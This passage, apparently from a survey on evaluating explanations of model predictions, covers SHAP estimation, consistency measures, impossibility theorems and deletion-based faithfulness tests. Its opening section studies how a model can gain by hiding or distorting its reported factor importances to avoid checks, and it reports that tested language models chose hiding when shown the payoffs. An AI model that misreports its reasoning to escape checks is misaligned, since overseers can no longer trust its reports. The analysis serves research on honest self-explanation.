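The guarantee fails if the report affects which factors the tester checks. Suppose two factors have true flip rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and the tester can afford to check only one of them, with three replacements. Checking factors in proportion to their reported importance seems sensible, but it gives the model a reason to hide some of them. The table compares average payoffs, assuming that no checks take place if the model rates everything at zero:

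| Model's report | Checks follow the report | Each factor has a fixed 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (honest) | −0.049 | −0.057 |
| 0.9 and 0 | −0.030 | −0.182 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.587 |

When the report determines which factors are checked, an honest report has the lowest payoff of the three. Even an honest report is penalized because D is noisy, and the model can avoid that penalty by rating a factor at zero. Zhang and colleagues base their proof on a model that rates everything at zero and so escapes all checks. But a model can also gain by hiding only the noisier factor, as the middle row shows.

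To solve this, they reserve part of the budget for checks that ignore the report. They prove that when the reserve exceeds some threshold, honesty has a better average payoff than rating everything at zero. In this example the threshold is about 8.5%. They acknowledge that this doesn't make honesty the best option. With a 10% reserve, honesty averages −0.050 and rating everything at zero averages −0.059, but hiding the second factor still does best at −0.045. Honesty overtakes it only when the reserve exceeds about 13%.

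Even then, some incentive to misreport usually remains. The penalty for a very small misreport is only the square of its size, but the misreport shifts checks towards less noisy factors in direct proportion to its size. So unless every factor is equally noisy, some slightly distorted report will score better than an exactly honest one, as long as any checks are allocated according to the report.

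The remaining gain is probably small in practice. Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best average payoff. It reported 63% of factors truthfully when checks followed the report and about 98% with a 10% reserve. The agent could choose from only 50 values for each factor, so the simulation would have missed very small distortions. When a table listed the payoffs, the five language models they tested also switched between honesty and hiding almost every time. The models were much less likely to pick the best report when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule.

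### Bias and variance in KernelSHAP

An unbiased estimate can be worse than a biased one. An estimate's average squared error is its variance plus its squared bias, so removing a tiny bias increases the error if it greatly increases the variance. KernelSHAP, a popular way to estimate SHAP attributions, is a good example.

An exact SHAP attribution requires the model's output for every subset of the features, which takes over a million runs for 20 features. KernelSHAP instead samples subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that a fit to all of them would give the exact SHAP values.

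Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP is statistically consistent but could not establish that it is unbiased. The fit inverts a matrix that records which features appeared together in the sampled subsets, then multiplies the inverse by a vector that records the model's outputs. Sampling makes both the matrix and the vector noisy, and the average of such a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

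They then built a provably unbiased version. The tester chooses the rule for sampling subsets, so the matrix can be calculated exactly. Only the vector is still noisy, and its errors average to zero in the SHAP estimates because the estimates depend on it linearly.

But the unbiased version was much less accurate. The table gives the average variance with 256 sampled subsets and the number of samples the unbiased version needed, compared with the original, to reach the same accuracy:

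| Dataset | Variance, original | Variance, unbiased | Samples needed by the unbiased version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 30 times as many |
| Bank marketing | 0.0006 | 0.0125 | 24 times as many |
| German credit | 0.0002 | 0.2561 | 1,269 times as many |

The original estimator's measured bias was zero to four decimal places on all three datasets, and Covert and Lee recommend using it. Its advantage can be seen in a model whose output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. The original would recover those contributions exactly from any reasonably varied set of subsets, while the unbiased version's estimates would still depend on which subsets it drew. Sampling each subset together with its complement (all the features it leaves out) made the original about nine times faster on average.

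Covert and Lee also prove that their unbiased version remains unbiased when the model's outputs are random. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of outputs, so replacing each output with a random draw with the same average doesn't change the average SHAP value. They use this to explain a model's behavior over a whole dataset. For the same reason, a tester could use sampled yes/no answers in place of probabilities, which would add noise but no bias. Sampled answers would bias estimates of the total variation distance, because it is computed from absolute values.

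### Whether the same explanation means the same prediction

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) call an explanation method consistent if inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Unlike statistical consistency, this property is unrelated to sample size. It also differs from the self-consistency that Parcalabescu and Frank discuss. From here on, "consistency" without "statistical" has Dasgupta and colleagues' meaning.

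Suppose a classifier labels a photo "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". The consistency for that photo is the probability that another photo with the same explanation also gets the label "savannah". Dasgupta and colleagues also define sufficiency, which is the same probability taken over every photo that contains a zebra, including those the method explained differently, such as with "contains a baobab tree". They average both measures over the kind of inputs the system will receive in use.

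Their sufficiency measure lets the rest of the input vary as it does in real data, whereas the sufficiency gap deletes it. Both of their measures use predicted labels, not probabilities.

A method can also have perfect consistency without being faithful. For example, it could highlight the first comma in every positive review and the first full stop in every negative one. Every review with a highlighted comma would then be positive. Sufficiency would reveal the problem, because many negative reviews also contain commas.

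To estimate consistency from a sample of n inputs, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each input with the others that have the same explanation and calculate the share with the same prediction. An input whose explanation appears nowhere else counts as zero. The estimate is the average over all n inputs. They use the same method for sufficiency, except that each input is compared with the others to which its explanation applies. They give this bound for both:

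average squared error ≤ 4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n − 1) · q(π)))²

The sum runs over all possible explanations π. Here p(π) is the share of inputs that receive explanation π, and q(π) is the share that p(π) is compared with. For consistency, the two shares are the same. The 4/n term bounds the variance, and the squared sum bounds the squared bias. The bias is always downward because rare explanations count as zero.

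The bound leads to a sample size. If there are R possible explanations, the average squared error is at most ε when

n ≥ R · (12/ε) · log(3/ε)

For a typical error of 0.1, ε is 0.01 and the formula requires about 6,800 inputs per possible explanation. The inputs don't need human labels, and far fewer can be enough. In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves was both the model and the explanation, so the true consistency was 1. The estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300 inputs, whereas the formula would require about 14 million.

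The variance part of the proof works for consistency but not for sufficiency in general. It assumes that replacing one input changes the estimate by at most 4/n. Suppose every input gets the same prediction, and each explanation applies only to its own input and to one input that they all share. The estimated sufficiency is then close to 1 if the sample includes the shared input and 0 if it doesn't, however large the sample is.

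Some explanation methods cannot be checked this way. Dasgupta and colleagues describe one method that gives every input a unique explanation and another that gives the same explanation to pairs of inputs with opposite predictions. With infinitely many possible inputs, a finite sample will almost certainly not contain both members of any pair, so the two methods look identical even though the first has a true consistency of 1 and the second 0.5. The same problem arose with a method that highlights every word of a film review. Its true consistency is 1, but its estimate was 0.0 because no two reviews in the sample were the same.

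A proof shows that SHAP has perfect consistency. Its values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical values must have the same output. But exact values rarely repeat, and the estimates of consistency on six datasets were between 0 and 0.03. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95 on census data but left it at 0 on a chess dataset. Rounding also changes what the tester is estimating, because the proof does not apply to rounded values.

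The 2024 paper *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. The amount of data needed to check an explanation is roughly inversely proportional to the share of inputs it covers. If an explanation covers one input in a million, a tester will need on the order of a million random inputs, because smaller samples will usually contain none that it covers. A tester who can run the model could write new inputs that the explanation covers, but those inputs might not resemble real ones.

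### What the proofs leave open

All of these proofs take the quantity to be estimated as given, so they can't show that it is the right one to measure. For one reading-comprehension question, a DeepSeek model answered "Not provided in the text" and rated only one of the ten paragraphs as important. Altering any of the ten changed its answer, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model's ratings didn't reflect what its answer depended on. But they used a different prompt for the altered questions and compared answers by their exact wording, so a reply of "Not stated" would count as a changed answer. The flip rate would then be an unbiased estimate of how often the wording changed, even if the meaning never did.

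The results also depend on the choice of replacements and factors. When Zhang and colleagues generated the replacements differently, the flip rates of individual factors changed noticeably. Merging the five factors in a set of questions about social bias into two raised the models' average score from 0.709 to 0.794, where 1 is perfect, although the models' reports had not changed.

Two good estimates can also give very different impressions of the same effect. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, an effect far too large to be due to chance. The flip rate is more useful for judging how many decisions would change, and the log-odds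 for judging whether gender influences the model at all.

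## Proofs about monotonicity and the limits of attributions

Even a tester who knows every probability exactly has to decide what a good attribution should look like. One popular requirement is monotonicity, the property that one quantity never falls when another rises, but researchers apply the word to several pairs of quantities. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found this kind of muddle across the field, with papers using one term for different properties and different terms for the same one. Four claims about explanations go by the name or rest on it:

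- If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's attribution does not fall.
- Adding features to the input in order of importance raises the score at every step.
- Enlarging a rationale never lowers the score.
- Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so a ranking of explanations stays the same when the score changes from probabilities to log-odds.

The claim about changed models is provably true of Shapley values, the attributions that SHAP computes. The claims about adding features, enlarging rationales and switching to log-odds do not hold in general.

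### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the score is the proceeds. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature arrives, over every order in which the features could be added to an empty input:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

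Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when the input contains only the features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The two words in "not bad" can be added to the input in only two orders. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 on an empty input, 0.4 on "not", 0.1 on "bad" and 0.8 on the whole phrase.

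| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| "bad", then "not" | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0 |

The equally weighted LIME-style sum gives the same two numbers. "Bad" again gets zero, although deleting it from the review lowers the probability by 0.4.

Shapley justified the method by showing that only its values satisfy four axioms, properties that any fair division should have. Completeness requires the values to add up to the difference between the full score and the empty one, here 0.3. Symmetry requires equal values for features that always have equal effects. A feature that never changes the score must get zero. When two models are added together, each feature's value must be the sum of its values for the two models.

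In 1985 Peyton Young showed that monotonicity could replace the last two axioms. Monotonicity requires that a feature's value not fall if its contribution to every set of other features stays the same or rises. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, call this "consistency", but it is unrelated to statistical consistency and to the property that Dasgupta and colleagues study. A Shapley value is an average of the feature's contributions with positive weights, so it cannot fall unless one of them does. For example, if a retrained model gives 0.2 to "bad" and 0.9 to "not bad", the two contributions of "bad" rise to −0.3 and +0.5, and its Shapley value rises from 0 to 0.1.

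The guarantee does not apply when some of a feature's contributions rise and others fall. Suppose the retrained model instead gives 0.02 to "bad" and 0.85 to "not bad". Deleting "bad" now lowers the probability by 0.45, more than before, but its Shapley value drops from 0 to −0.015. So even this axiom does not ensure that attributions rise and fall with comprehensiveness. It also compares two models, so it cannot show whether an explanation of one model is accurate. Occlusion satisfies the axiom too, because it uses only a feature's contribution when added last. But occlusion fails completeness, since its values for "not bad" add up to 1.1.

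*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that completeness, linearity and the rule that an irrelevant feature gets a score of zero tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement among methods that share these axioms is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Adding words one at a time

A simple test of an attribution starts with an empty input, adds the features in order of importance and checks that the score rises each time. Testers can start from either end of the ranking. With the words "not" and "bad", adding "bad" first makes the probability fall from 0.5 to 0.1, then rise to 0.8 when "not" is added. If they add "not" first, it falls to 0.4 before rising to 0.8.

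Both orders fail, so no attribution could pass. They fail because the model handles negation correctly, and blaming the attribution would penalize it for describing a model with that skill. It would be fairer to compare each order with the best one available for the same input.

The same path is a counterexample to the claim about rationales. Adding "bad" to an empty rationale lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, and expanding it to "not bad" raises the score to 0.8. This is a problem for a developer who wants the fewest words that keep the probability of "positive" at 0.5 or above. The obvious procedure is to delete one word at a time until any further deletion would take the score below 0.5. It stops immediately at "not bad" because neither word alone reaches 0.5, even though the empty review does.

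### The search for the smallest sufficient reason

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, worked out how much harder this makes the search. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes/no questions. To test a set of features, they keep those features fixed and set each of the others by tossing a fair coin. If the tree's answer stays the same with probability at least δ, the set is a δ-sufficient reason. The probability comes entirely from the coin tosses, since the tree outputs only yes or no. In Dasgupta and colleagues' definition of sufficiency, the other features instead vary as they do in real data.

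In one example, an input has three features, all present, and the tree answers yes. The probabilities given for this example imply that the tree answers yes to every input except those with exactly two features present.

| Features kept | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| any one | 1/2 |
| any two | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

With δ set to 5/8, a search that deletes one feature at a time cannot remove any, because every set of two features falls below that threshold, even though keeping no features would meet it.

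This cannot happen when δ is 1. If a set of features guarantees the answer, so does any larger set containing it. So once no single deletion works, no larger deletion can work, and the one-at-a-time procedure quickly finds a minimal reason, meaning one that contains no smaller sufficient reason. For δ below 1, the procedure may stop at a set that isn't minimal. Arenas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find a minimal reason in polynomial time for every tree and every δ unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

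A minimum reason, one with the fewest features, is hard to find even when δ is 1. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that approximating its size is also hard, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The problem is harder for general logic circuits, where even checking a proposed reason means counting how many completions of the input leave the answer unchanged.

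A tree is easier to explain if switching a feature on never changes its answer from yes to no. Keeping a feature that is on can then only help explain a "yes", and keeping one that is off can only hurt, so an algorithm can discard the features that are off and try deleting the rest one at a time. Models of language rarely have this property, since adding "not" to a favorable sentence usually makes it unfavorable. But these theorems concern the worst case, and Arenas and colleagues found that general-purpose logic solvers could handle practical instances.

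The results also concern searching for rationales, not scoring them. They undermine the claim that a rationale is the shortest one that would suffice. A 20-word review has about a million possible rationales, which a tester could check in full given enough time, but a 200-word review has far too many to try.

### From probabilities to log-odds

Suppose that a model gives each of two reviews a probability of 0.99 of being positive. A tester removes the words that each of two explanation methods ranks highest:

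| | First review after removal | Second review after removal | Mean fall in probability | Mean fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 3.50 |
| Method 2 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 3.07 |

Method 2 is better if the score is the probability, and Method 1 is better if it is the log-odds. In probability, Method 1 scores 0.08 higher on the first review and 0.20 lower on the second. In log-odds, it scores 1.69 higher on the first and only 0.85 lower on the second, because log-odds stretch out differences near 0 and 1.

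Both reviews start at 0.99, so this reversal does not depend on unequal starting points. A function that always rises preserves the order of individual numbers but can change the order of their averages. Rescaling is safer, and no ranking changes when Shanklin and colleagues divide every score in their four-input example by 20 to turn it into a probability. A tester can also avoid the problem by counting the inputs on which each method produces the larger fall, since that count is the same for both scores (here, one each). However, this count gives a tiny win the same weight as a huge one.

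Because Shapley values average over many altered inputs, their ranking can reverse even for a single input when the model's output is measured in log-odds instead of probability. Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C, and its probability is 0.60 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone, 0.90 with A and C, and 0.98 with B and C. The Shapley value of A minus that of B is the average of two differences in output, A alone minus B alone and A with C minus B with C. In probability, this average is (0.10 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.01, so A ranks higher. In log-odds, it is (0.41 − 1.69) / 2 = −0.64, so B ranks higher.

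In log-odds, "not" has a Shapley value of 1.59 in "not bad", and "bad" has a value of −0.20. "Bad" was neutral in probabilities but now counts against the prediction, though the model is the same. The procedure for credit refusals that Shanklin and colleagues examine uses log-odds, and it could produce different reasons if it used probabilities. Log-odds are also common in work on language models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-odds of the next token as its score. Neither choice is wrong. A lender who multiplies the probability of default by the size of a loan has reason to care about changes in probability, while a developer looking for a faint influence on near-certain answers will find it more easily in log-odds. A tester with neither reason could report both.

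### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

People often use an attribution to guess what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a rejected applicant with a positive attribution for income might conclude that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, such guesses are not guaranteed to be better than chance. It quotes a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The zero for "bad" shows how that inference can go wrong.

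The theorem, published in PNAS in 2024, covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

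The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for any behavior inside that range, models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

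Most of the proof appears in a hypothetical example where a model's probability of approving a loan depends only on income. If the baseline income is $20,000, completeness and linearity allow only one attribution for income, which is the model's output at the applicant's income minus its output at $20,000.

| Income | Approval, model 1 | Approval, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
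| $45,000 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| $50,000 (applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| $55,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Attribution for income | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Earning $5,000 more would help the applicant under model 1 and hurt them under model 2, but the attribution is 0.30 in both cases. The main step of the proof shows that any model behavior near the applicant can occur with any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the behavior near the applicant, then adjust the model's output elsewhere until the attribution reaches the value they want.

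To prove the theorem, suppose that a user has some rule for deciding from the attributions whether more income helps. The rule's lowest chance of being right about any model where more income helps, plus its lowest chance for any model where it doesn't, cannot exceed 1, because some pair of models has the same attributions even though more income helps in only one of them. A coin toss already reaches this limit, since it has a 0.5 chance of being right in either case.

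Attribution methods also fail on models that nobody trained to defeat a user's rule. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether such failures are rare by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the right answers by moving a feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range and watching the output. In almost every case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at telling which direction would raise the output and whether the feature mattered at all. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, and the image tests treated single pixels as features, which few people would want explained.

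A better reply is that an attribution of 0.30 correctly accounts for the difference between this applicant and someone earning $20,000, but the applicant is wrong to use it to predict the effect of a small raise. If the baseline were $48,000, model 1 would give an attribution of +0.02 and model 2 would give −0.02, so the sign would show whether a small raise increases or decreases the model's output. The theorem's assumptions exclude such a baseline. Its lesson is therefore partly that the baseline should suit the question, although most users of SHAP take the training data as the baseline.

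The theorem applies most directly to probability tests that treat an attribution as a prediction of how the score responds to small changes in a feature. SHAP may do badly on such a test even when it is computed correctly. The theorem does not strictly apply to tests that delete words, because a word can only be present or absent, but the "not bad" example shows that a similar failure is possible there. It also doesn't cover written explanations, or rationales that people choose without using attributions.

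The theorem does not rule out measuring probabilities directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing so by running the model on many nearby inputs. They prove that this works as long as the output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with a probability above 90%, with no false positives. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so whole images or documents take a lot of computation. But a loan applicant asking about one feature would do better to request a few extra runs than a SHAP value.

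### No free lunch

Another theorem covers more methods but gives a weaker guarantee. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular attribution methods all approximate the complex model with a simple one. They differ in how they measure the error and in the set of altered inputs they fit the simple model to, called a neighborhood. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features off. SmoothGrad adds random noise, and plain gradients are the limit as that noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input down towards zero.

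Let d be the smallest value that a simple model's largest error over all inputs can take. Han and colleagues show that for any explanation, however accurate in its own neighborhood, there is another neighborhood where its largest error is at least d. They prove this by finding the input on which the explanation is most wrong and building a neighborhood that includes it. The error there must be at least d, because no simple model keeps all its errors below d.

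For "not bad", each simple model is a constant plus a fixed amount for each word present, so its predictions for the empty review and the full phrase have the same total as its predictions for the two single words. The actual probabilities total 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for the first pair and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for the second. The simple model's four errors must account for the difference of 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.2 or more. Occlusion is exactly right for the full phrase and the two single words. But the drops it measures from removing each word separately add up to 1.1, while removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.3, so its prediction for the empty review is off by 0.8.

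The theorem does not establish how unusual the bad neighborhood is. It might contain only inputs that nobody will ever enter, and then the explanation's failure there hardly matters. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues differs mainly in that it concerns the range of changes the user asked about.

The theorem also does not apply when d is zero, which happens when the model is simple. Han and colleagues use this exception to check methods, which should recover a linear model when given one. On continuous data, gradients and SmoothGrad recover the model's weights. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients instead return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, its gradient is 2 and its occlusion score is 6. If its value is 0, its occlusion score is 0 however large its weight. Han and colleagues count this against occlusion,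 but the score could equally reflect a different sense of importance, since a feature at zero adds nothing to the output now but could add a great deal if it changed.

This result affects any test that ranks methods by perturbing inputs. To illustrate it, Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy and altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction. When they replaced the features with zero, Integrated Gradients and the methods that switch features off did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Ju and colleagues found the same bias on film reviews.

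Rankings need not be arbitrary. Once a tester has fixed the neighborhood and the measure of error, they can compute the best simple explanation. But their reason for choosing the neighborhood must be independent of the explanation method. For example, someone checking which errors in a credit file would matter should replace entries with other plausible ones, because zeros and random noise don't resemble the entries in a corrected file.

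### Rankings that have to survive retraining

Some explanations are supposed to hold for more than one model. For example, a bank that retrains its model every month might want a stable ranking of the reasons for its decisions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking orders every pair of features.

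The core of the proof can be shown with two features, income and tax paid, that are almost interchangeable, so that some equally accurate models rely more on income and others more on tax. A stable ranking must be the same for all these models. If it puts income first, it is wrong about the models that rely more on tax, and if it puts tax first, it is wrong about the others. The bank can avoid this error by declaring a tie, but then the ranking is no longer complete.

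The result affects tests that compare explanations across retrained models. It has little bearing on a test of one fixed model, whose own probabilities can show whether it responds more to income or to tax.

### More than one number per feature

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single explanation of a single decision provides no tangible information about the model's decision rule unless the user can assume that the rule is simple or robust. The paper suggests supplying more than one explanation for the same input. Another remedy is to not limit the explanation to one number per feature.

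For "not bad", a tester could report −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad", and +0.8 for the two words together. Starting from 0.5 and adding the terms for whichever words are present gives all four probabilities exactly. Shapley values split the +0.8 equally between the words, so "not" gets 0.3 and "bad" gets zero.

Lou and colleagues explain language models in this way. Their explanations include effects that appear only when every word in a group is present and effects that appear when any one of them is. The second kind accounts for redundant words. The number of possible groups doubles with each added word, but they report that a prompt usually has only 50 to 150 that matter. The resulting sums closely match the models' log-odds across the possible combinations of masked words.

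An explanation like this makes a definite prediction for every combination of deletions, so a tester can check it directly against the model's probabilities. But 150 numbers are a lot for a person to read, and a close match on masked prompts doesn't guarantee a close match on reworded ones.

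## Experiments that remove words and watch the probabilities

Most explanations in use are much simpler than a list of 150 effects. Researchers usually compare these explanations by altering the text and measuring how the model's output changes.

### The standard experiment

The explanation method ranks the words by importance. The tester measures comprehensiveness by deleting the top-ranked words or replacing them with something neutral, then measures the sufficiency gap by keeping only those words. The tester repeats this at several cut-offs on hundreds of texts, averages the results, and compares them with the averages for other explanations.

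This procedure became standard in language processing with ERASER, the benchmark from DeYoung and colleagues. They adapted rank-order deletion from a test for image classifiers. ERASER's texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to clinical trial reports averaging nearly 4,800.

Deleting almost any words can lower the probability, so a fall means little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also ranked the words at random, ten times, and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the comprehensiveness (higher is better) and then the sufficiency gap (lower is better):

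| Dataset | Attention | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME beat the random ranking every time. Attention was practically no better than random on FEVER, and its sufficiency gap on e-SNLI was worse than the random ranking's.

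### Text with missing words

Classifiers normally learn from complete sentences, so a sentence with missing words may be out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. The predicted probability may then fall because the text is odd, even if the missing words didn't matter. Deleting "gorgeous" from "a gorgeous, moving drama" leaves ordinary English, but deleting "was" from "the film was gorgeous" does not. An explanation that ranks grammatical words highly could therefore score well only because deleting them garbles the sentence.

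*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be in images. The original classifier was right on 76.68% of normal photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant color, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. But new classifiers trained on photographs altered the same way got 63.53% of the altered photographs right. Most of the information needed was still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

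For text, the evidence is mixed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) tested RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. After ordinary training as a classifier, RoBERTa did worse on fully masked texts than a rule that always picks the most common label. A model that handled missing words sensibly would at least have matched that rule.

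Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found less of a problem. They added increasing amounts of random noise to reasonable explanations and checked whether plain removal ranked the less noisy ones higher. It often failed on images but was right almost every time on two text datasets. However, noise is easier to detect than a difference between two competent methods. The two findings are compatible, because odd text could lower every explanation's score without changing the ranking.

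Removing words can also raise a probability. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give an example in which a model assigned a higher probability to a film review being positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole sentence. They compared four small models on six datasets with human rationales, and one model, ModernBERT, had a negative sufficiency gap overall. They suggest interpreting the gap as the effect of the surrounding words. A gap near zero could then mean that the surrounding words had no effect, or that some supported the answer and others opposed it.

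Kamp and colleagues got similar averages whether they removed the surrounding words or masked them. This is mildly reassuring, but both methods produce text that nobody would write.

### Changing the model

The proposed remedies differ in what they alter, and some of them end up testing a different model from the one that needed explaining:

| Remedy | What it changes | Which model the result describes |
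|---|---|---|
| Retraining after removal | The training data and the model | New models trained on altered data |
| Training with random masks | The model, before anyone uses it | The model in use, if its developers trained it this way |
| Fine-tuning a copy | A copy of the model, and how much text is removed | The copy |
| Natural replacement | The altered text | The original model |
| Random comparisons | The standard for a good score | The original model |

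Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked ones, and trains a new classifier from scratch. If the new classifier is much less accurate, the replaced pixels held information that was hard to recover from the rest of the image. Testing 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, with five classifiers for each combination, required training about 1,350 networks. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better.

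Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one that produced the explanations. Their own demonstration shows why this matters. They built a dataset with 16 features that all contained shared noise, and only four also contained a signal about the label, which was much weaker than the noise. They removed the 12 features without the signal first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With ROAR, it held up until they began removing the four informative features, and they took this as evidence for ROAR.

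However, the original model probably did use the 12 other features. Suppose one feature is signal plus noise, another is the noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The noise feature contains no information about the label by itself, but removing it ruins the prediction. A model can cancel the shared noise in the 16-feature dataset in the same way. If so, the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly showed what the model relied on, while a retrained model could learn to cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR measures which features contain information that the remaining ones can't replace, which is useful for understanding a dataset but doesn't explain why a particular model gave a particular answer.

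The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class to the retrained classifier. If an explanation method marks all the pixels that make up a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the new classifier can learn to recognize. A good explanation would then look bad because accuracy would barely fall. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry heat maps.

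Madsen and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by including masked texts when they train the model. They leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on unmasked text. They also tested statistically whether the model's internal activity on masked texts was similar to its activity on known examples. Masked texts consistently passed this test only for models trained with masks, although texts from a few datasets failed when every token was masked.

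They then masked the words that each of nine attribution methods ranked highest, a few at a time, and recalculated the ranking at each step so that a word could move up once its duplicate was masked. Their measure is the area between the accuracy curve for this order and the curve for random masking, so a score of zero means the method did no better than random masking. On short film reviews, occlusion scored 51.6%, while a gradient method scored 12.2%. But occlusion's score dropped to 16.6% when they ignored whether each word supported or opposed the answer, so much of its lead came from that information. Occlusion also alters the text in the same way as the test, which gives it the circular advantage that Ju and colleagues describe.

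Training with masks is the cleanest of the remedies that change the model, because the tester can examine the same model that is in use. It doesn't help someone auditing a model that was trained without masks. Madsen and colleagues tried it only on models designed to fill in masked words, and they expect it to be harder with models that generate text.

Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, then never remove a larger share of words at test time than they masked in training. Suppose the limit is 10% and an explanation highlights 40 words of a 100-word text. The tester removes at most 10 of the 40, chosen at random, and averages the results over many draws. The copy's training does not depend on any explanation, so the positions of the missing words can't reveal what a particular method highlighted. But fine-tuning may have changed which words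 the copy relies on, so the results may not apply to the original model.

As published, all three procedures measure accuracy instead of probabilities, so they miss any loss of confidence that leaves the predicted label unchanged. None of them has to work this way, and a tester could just as easily read probabilities from a model trained with masks.

### Changing the text

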